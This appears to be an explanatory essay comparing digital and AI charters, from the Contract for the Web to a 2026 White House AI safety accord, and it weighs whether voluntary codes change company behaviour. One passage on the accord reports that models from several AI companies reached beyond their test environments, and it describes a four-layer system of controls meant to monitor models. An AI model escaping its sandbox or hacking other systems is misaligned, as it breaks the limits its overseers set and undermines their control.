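The definition of an AI system, which the OECD updated in November 2023, is the part of its principles with the clearest legal effect. Software counts as AI if it infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. The EU's AI Act uses the updated definition, as does the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The definition partly addresses Jerry Fishenden's warning to the Lords that suppliers would stop calling their products AI to escape regulation. It applies according to how the software works, whatever the supplier calls it, although lawyers can still argue about what "infers" means.

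### The Contract for the Web

Berners-Lee's own text took longer. In November 2018 his World Wide Web Foundation published a short set of founding principles, which Google and Facebook signed. Fortune (2018) called the contract "light on details" at that stage. More than 80 organisations then spent ten months negotiating the details, and over 600 people responded to a public consultation. Some of the companies the Contract was supposed to restrain helped to write it. The Contract for the Web website lists Google and Microsoft among the core group's ten members, along with Wikimedia and the French and German governments. Half the members of the working groups came from civil society, 35% from the private sector and 15% from governments.

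The final Contract for the Web (2019) has three principles for each of three groups:

- **Governments** will connect everyone to the internet, keep all of it available all the time, and protect people's privacy and data rights.
- **Companies** will make the internet affordable and accessible, respect privacy and personal data, and develop technologies that "support the best in humanity and challenge the worst".
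- **Citizens** will create and collaborate on the web, build communities that respect civil discourse and human dignity, and fight for the web.

The Contract for the Web has 76 clauses under its principles, some of them quite exact. One, for example, set a target that one gigabyte of mobile data should cost no more than 2% of average monthly income by 2025. That is the closest any of these modern charters comes to the fixed sums in Magna Carta, and anyone with price and income data can check whether the target was met.

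Over 160 organisations backed the Contract at its launch, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to the Web Foundation's *Launching the Contract for the Web* (2019). TechRadar's *Creator of the web reveals plan to save the internet from itself* noted that Amazon and Apple were missing. The governments of Germany, France and Ghana had signed the founding principles, a smaller commitment than accepting every clause of the final text.

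### One clause worked through

Principle 5, on companies and privacy, shows how the Contract would work in a dispute. One of its clauses limits data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and necessary" for specified and legitimate purposes. Suppose a company that has signed the Contract runs a weather app. The app needs a user's location to give her a forecast, but the company also stores a record of her movements and sells it to advertisers.

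A forecast does not require the record of her movements, so this looks like a breach. The company could reply that its privacy policy listed advertising as a second purpose, and that advertisers need the record. The outcome would then depend on whether selling the record is a "legitimate" purpose, and the Contract does not define that word or provide a tribunal to interpret it. Other clauses are easier to apply. For example, the Contract says companies should give each user a control panel for privacy settings, and anyone can check whether the app has one.

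Under the Contract for the Web, the user could complain to the company, which should offer a way to report privacy harms but need only remedy them "as required by law". She could also campaign for the company to comply, as citizens are asked to do in principle 9. The Web Foundation could have criticised the company in public, but it had no power under the Contract to investigate, fine or expel anyone.

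If she lived in the EU, she could go to a data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets very similar limits on collecting data, and the authority can fine companies that break them, whether or not they have signed the Contract. In a country without such a law, she would have nobody to turn to.

The drafters seem to have understood this, because principle 3 calls on governments to pass data protection laws and set up independent regulators that can impose penalties. The Contract is best read as a programme for legislation, with promises from companies in the meantime. Its website went further, predicting that the Contract would become "a strong mechanism" for holding each party accountable.

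### The foundation's closure and Berners-Lee's later proposals

The Web Foundation closed at the end of September 2024. In a letter, Berners-Lee and his co-founder, Rosemary Leith, explained the decision (Web Foundation, 2024). Nearly 70% of the world's people were now online, up from just over 20% when the foundation began work in 2009, and many other organisations were defending users' rights. They also wrote that social media's business model had turned users' data into a commodity and concentrated power, and that they wanted Berners-Lee to focus on giving people back control of their data.

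The first two reasons are plausible for a charity that had worked mainly on access. But the complaint about social media describes the problem that the Contract, backed by both Google and Facebook, was supposed to address five years earlier. The letter links to the Contract but doesn't say who would look after it or check on its signatories.

Berners-Lee turned instead to Solid, a set of technical standards that he had been developing for years. With Solid, people keep their data in personal online stores and decide which apps may use it. The weather company would have to ask the user for access to her location history, and she could later withdraw permission. This would give her some of the control that principle 5 only promised. However, companies don't have to adopt Solid, and it cannot erase copies that an app has already made. Large companies whose income depends on holding people's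 data have little reason to switch.

In a Guardian article in September 2025, Berners-Lee called for a non-profit body for international AI research, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory where he invented the web. He also wanted AI assistants to work for their users as doctors and lawyers do, under laws and codes of conduct. A professional body can strike off a doctor, a kind of enforcement the Contract lacks. Governments would have to create something similar for AI assistants.

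### The six texts compared

Privacy appears in all six texts, but other demands are less common. Giddens made education one of his five points. The OECD principles ask governments to teach people the skills to use AI, and the Contract sets a target for digital skills, but the Asilomar principles have nothing comparable. Only the Asilomar principles set terms for superintelligence. Giddens and the Contract both address concentrated power, and the Contract asks governments to enforce competition law.

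Giddens's fifth point, that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, has no full equivalent in the 2019 texts. The later AI Act comes closest. It bans manipulation and deception by AI, but only when the system causes significant harm or is likely to. The Act also exempts military uses, so it does not cover the autonomous weapons that worried both Giddens and the Asilomar researchers.

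There is no evidence that Giddens influenced any of the later texts. The Contract's website lists fourteen sources, including the GDPR and the Association for Progressive Communications' Internet Rights Charter, and his article is not among them.

| Text | Addressees | Main demands | Enforcement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berners-Lee's call (2014) | Governments and companies | Privacy, free speech, net neutrality, national bills of rights | Public pressure | No single charter; the Contract for the Web followed |
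| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Mainly AI researchers and developers | Safety, human control, shared benefits, no arms race in autonomous weapons | None | Still open for signature |
| Giddens's charter (2018) | Governments and public agencies, to govern technology companies | Common good, intelligibility, privacy, education, no autonomous power to hurt or deceive | None; the related AI code would have had a seal of approval | No cross-sector AI code; a narrower British code on personal data is due |
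| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | Everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI | Self-assessment; fines under the later AI Act | Partly reflected in law; main high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Governments and AI actors | Five principles for AI and five recommendations to governments | Reporting and peer pressure | In use, last revised in 2024 |
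| Contract for the Web (2019) | Governments, companies and citizens | Access, privacy, humane technology, civil discourse | Public pressure and existing law | Web Foundation closed in 2024 |

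## Do charters and codes change what companies do?

Most of these texts can't be enforced, so they depend on companies choosing to follow them, and critics doubt that companies will. Some think the comparison with Magna Carta is misleading, and others find the principles too vague to follow. One experiment suggests that reading a code has little effect on people's decisions, and some critics suspect that companies sign to avoid legislation. Most of this criticism dates from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so it needs checking against what AI companies have done since. The best evidence comes from promises that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Six companies signed a new set in September 2026.

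### Is Magna Carta the right model?

The barons forced King John to grant Magna Carta, and nobody has that kind of power over a technology company. The barons also looked after people like themselves. The charter's most famous protections applied to free men, when much of the English population was unfree.

In *Digital Citizenship*, an essay for Magna Carta's anniversary in 2015, the political theorist Richard Barbrook similarly argued that the English Bill of Rights of 1689, the French declaration of 1789 and the American Bill of Rights of 1791 described liberty in universal terms but in practice excluded women, enslaved Africans and men without property.

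Two of Barbrook's other examples concern enforcement. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised many freedoms, but citizens who tried to use them soon found that the state did not honor them. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution is binding law that protects private communications, but Barbrook argued that it failed to stop mass surveillance because Congress and the courts went along with the National Security Agency. If he is right, even a binding charter needs institutions willing to apply it.

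Guy Aitchison, another political theorist, defended the comparison in openDemocracy's *Digital rights and freedoms*. He agreed that it would be foolish to look for answers in a document "drawn up by feudal barons". But the Levellers, who demanded democratic reforms during the English civil war, drew on Magna Carta, and so did campaigners against slavery. Aitchison thought Berners-Lee's call could belong to the same tradition, in which people excluded from a right adopt its language and fight to extend it.

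This is a good defence of Magna Carta as a symbol, but its influence was slow, since the Levellers came more than four centuries after Runnymede. Anyone can also invoke it. Aitchison complained that Conservative politicians treated Magna Carta as "enough" when they proposed replacing Britain's Human Rights Act with a weaker bill of rights. He also credits the campaigns inspired by the charter, rather than the charter itself, for the change. Barbrook also wanted a charter, a "Net Bill of Rights" that would guarantee access to knowledge and technology as well as privacy and free speech.

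### One word, several meanings

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, collected 84 AI guidelines and sorted their contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Privacy appeared in 47.

The guidelines overlapped mostly in the names of their principles. They differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Under the heading of fairness, some drafters wanted developers to remove bias from their data, some wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, and others wanted everyone to share in the benefits of AI.

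Even the narrow question of bias has several answers. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. The software is equally accurate for both groups, approving 80% of the people who would repay and mistakenly approving 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
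| Approved, and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, but would default | 8 | 14 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approved loans that default | 14% | 37% |

The bank can call this fair because a reliable borrower has the same chance of a loan in either group, while a campaigner can call it unfair because the bank approves far fewer people in group B. To raise group B's approval rate to 56%, the bank would have to make 18 more loans. Only six reliable borrowers in the group are still without one, so at least twelve of the new loans would default. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the software makes mistakes, the bank cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. The Lords AI committee, the EU's experts and the OECD all asked for fairness without saying which definition to use.

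Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, explained in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) why such gaps matter more in AI than in medicine. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which are also very general. But Mittelstadt found that AI development lacks four things that help doctors to apply theirs:

- **A common aim.** Doctors owe a duty to their patients. The bank's developers work for the bank, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's.
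- **A professional history.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many fields and have no shared tradition.
- **Tested methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and past cases to turn principles into decisions. Developers have few equivalents that they know to work.
- **Accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise. A developer usually needs no licence, so there is none to lose.

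The best defence of vague charters is that good laws are often vague too. Drivers and surgeons must take "reasonable care", and courts have worked out what that means case by case. General wording also lets people begin before they agree on the details. Mittelstadt himself wanted to keep principles, and proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems and giving more responsibility to the organisations that employ them. The bank could follow a principle of "fairness" if a regulator or court told it which definition applied to loans, but the charters of 2018 and 2019 gave nobody the job of deciding.

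### The experiment on the ACM code

A precise code would still be useless if people ignored it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics that it updated in 2018. That year Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, of North Carolina State University, published an experiment called *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

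Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven vignettes, short stories that ended in a decision, on subjects including collecting users' data, honesty towards customers and whether to report a problem. They showed some participants the ACM code of ethics and told them to consider it, but did not show it to a control group. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any vignette, among either students or professionals.

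The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve behaviour by circulating a document. But the experiment tested only how a brief reading affected imaginary decisions, with no job or bonus at stake. Some participants may already have known the respectable choice, leaving little for the code to improve, and a study of 168 people could easily miss a small effect. It also did not test years of training, or a workplace where managers enforce the code.

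Defenders of codes can reply that codes work mainly by giving employees and customers something to hold a company to, rather than by being read. Google shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The protest had changed the company's conduct, and the principles recorded that change for almost seven years, but Google could remove the pledge without anyone else's permission, and did so in February 2025.

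### Signing to put off the law

"Ethics washing" means publishing ethical principles to look responsible or to delay regulation, without changing conduct. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the EU guidelines in April 2019, in an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel titled *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He was a member of the expert group that wrote the guidelines.

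Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted four ethicists in the group of 52 and called the result lukewarm and deliberately vague.

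This account comes from one participant, Metzinger, who had lost the argument, but it is consistent with the published text. It shows how companies can weaken a charter without opposing it. Metzinger also thought the guidelines were the best available in the world.

Berners-Lee's Contract for the Web raised a similar suspicion, because Google and Facebook backed it. Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Google and Facebook Join Tim Berners-Lee’s ‘Contract for the Web’* that both companies would gain customers if more people came online. They signed in the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. European law was already forcing both companies to take privacy more seriously, so some of their promises required little extra of them. In November 2019, the month of the Contract's launch, Amnesty International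 argued in *Surveillance Giants* that the two companies' business model was incompatible with the right to privacy. Amnesty was criticising the business model, not the Contract, but if it was right, neither company could keep its promise on privacy without changing how it made money.

Meyer quotes Berners-Lee as saying, "We're not expecting anyone to do it out of altruism". Days before the launch of the founding principles in 2018, Berners-Lee had said that the technology giants might need to be broken up, so their support evidently did not stop him from criticizing them.

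A stronger reply is that voluntary texts can prepare the way for law by giving legislators wording that people have already argued over and showing where they agree. The AI Act turned one of Metzinger's lost red lines, on social scoring, into a ban, but not the one on weapons. A voluntary text therefore helps only if a legislature later wants to act, and it gives politicians who prefer to leave the industry alone a reason to wait.

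### What companies did after 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

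Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. The eight commitments contained no clear tests for whether a company had kept them, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The wording still required a lot of judgement, for example in deciding whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

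The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator, which made 480 pairs of company and indicator. They gave a pair one point if the documents showed that the company had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points) and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all scored at least 60% and were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

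Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's permission. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because the researchers measured what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the sixteen barely develop models of their own, so the commitment on weights did not suit them. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the study could not separate the effect of the promise from what companies would have done anyway. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models and published the results without any promise to the White House.

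The results still undermine the claim that voluntary commitments are always empty, because leading companies could document most of what they had promised. They also support the complaint about vagueness. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence required, fit the kind of company that makes them, and let the public verify what happened. They also suggested that each company issue a report six months after signing. The White House had created no way to monitor the 2023 promises, so the first systematic check came from university researchers two years later.

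### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, and the accord covers frontier models, the most capable ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

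1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

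The clause on hacking had an obvious cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

The accord is narrower than the codes of 2018 and 2019. Its four layers leave out education, personal data and the power of large companies, all of which worried Giddens. But it is more specific about who does what. The Lords AI committee would only have asked organisations to consider ethics boards, while the six companies have agreed to a board committee with a particular job. They have also agreed to let an outsider check their work, which neither the Asilomar principles nor the Contract for the Web required of any company.

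The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The last promise is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

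The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors have no deadline, and it is unclear whether anyone outside each company and its board will see the results.

The choice of auditor could matter even more. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) noted that the accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit so narrow that it misses the main risks, and still keep its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from strict rules about who may do it, but the objection is sound. Financial auditors already work under independence rules that readers of a company's accounts can look up.

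Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, complained more broadly that companies can decide how much oversight they get (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the text contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A company could therefore receive a damning audit and release its model anyway, unless its board objected.

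People disagree about whether the accord delays legislation or prepares for it. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump compared the document to "a constitution". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. However, draft state and federal rules already included requirements for internal controls and outside auditors, so legislators did not need to take the idea from the accord.

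Five of the six signatories, all but SpaceX, had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored well on those commitments, are not among the six.
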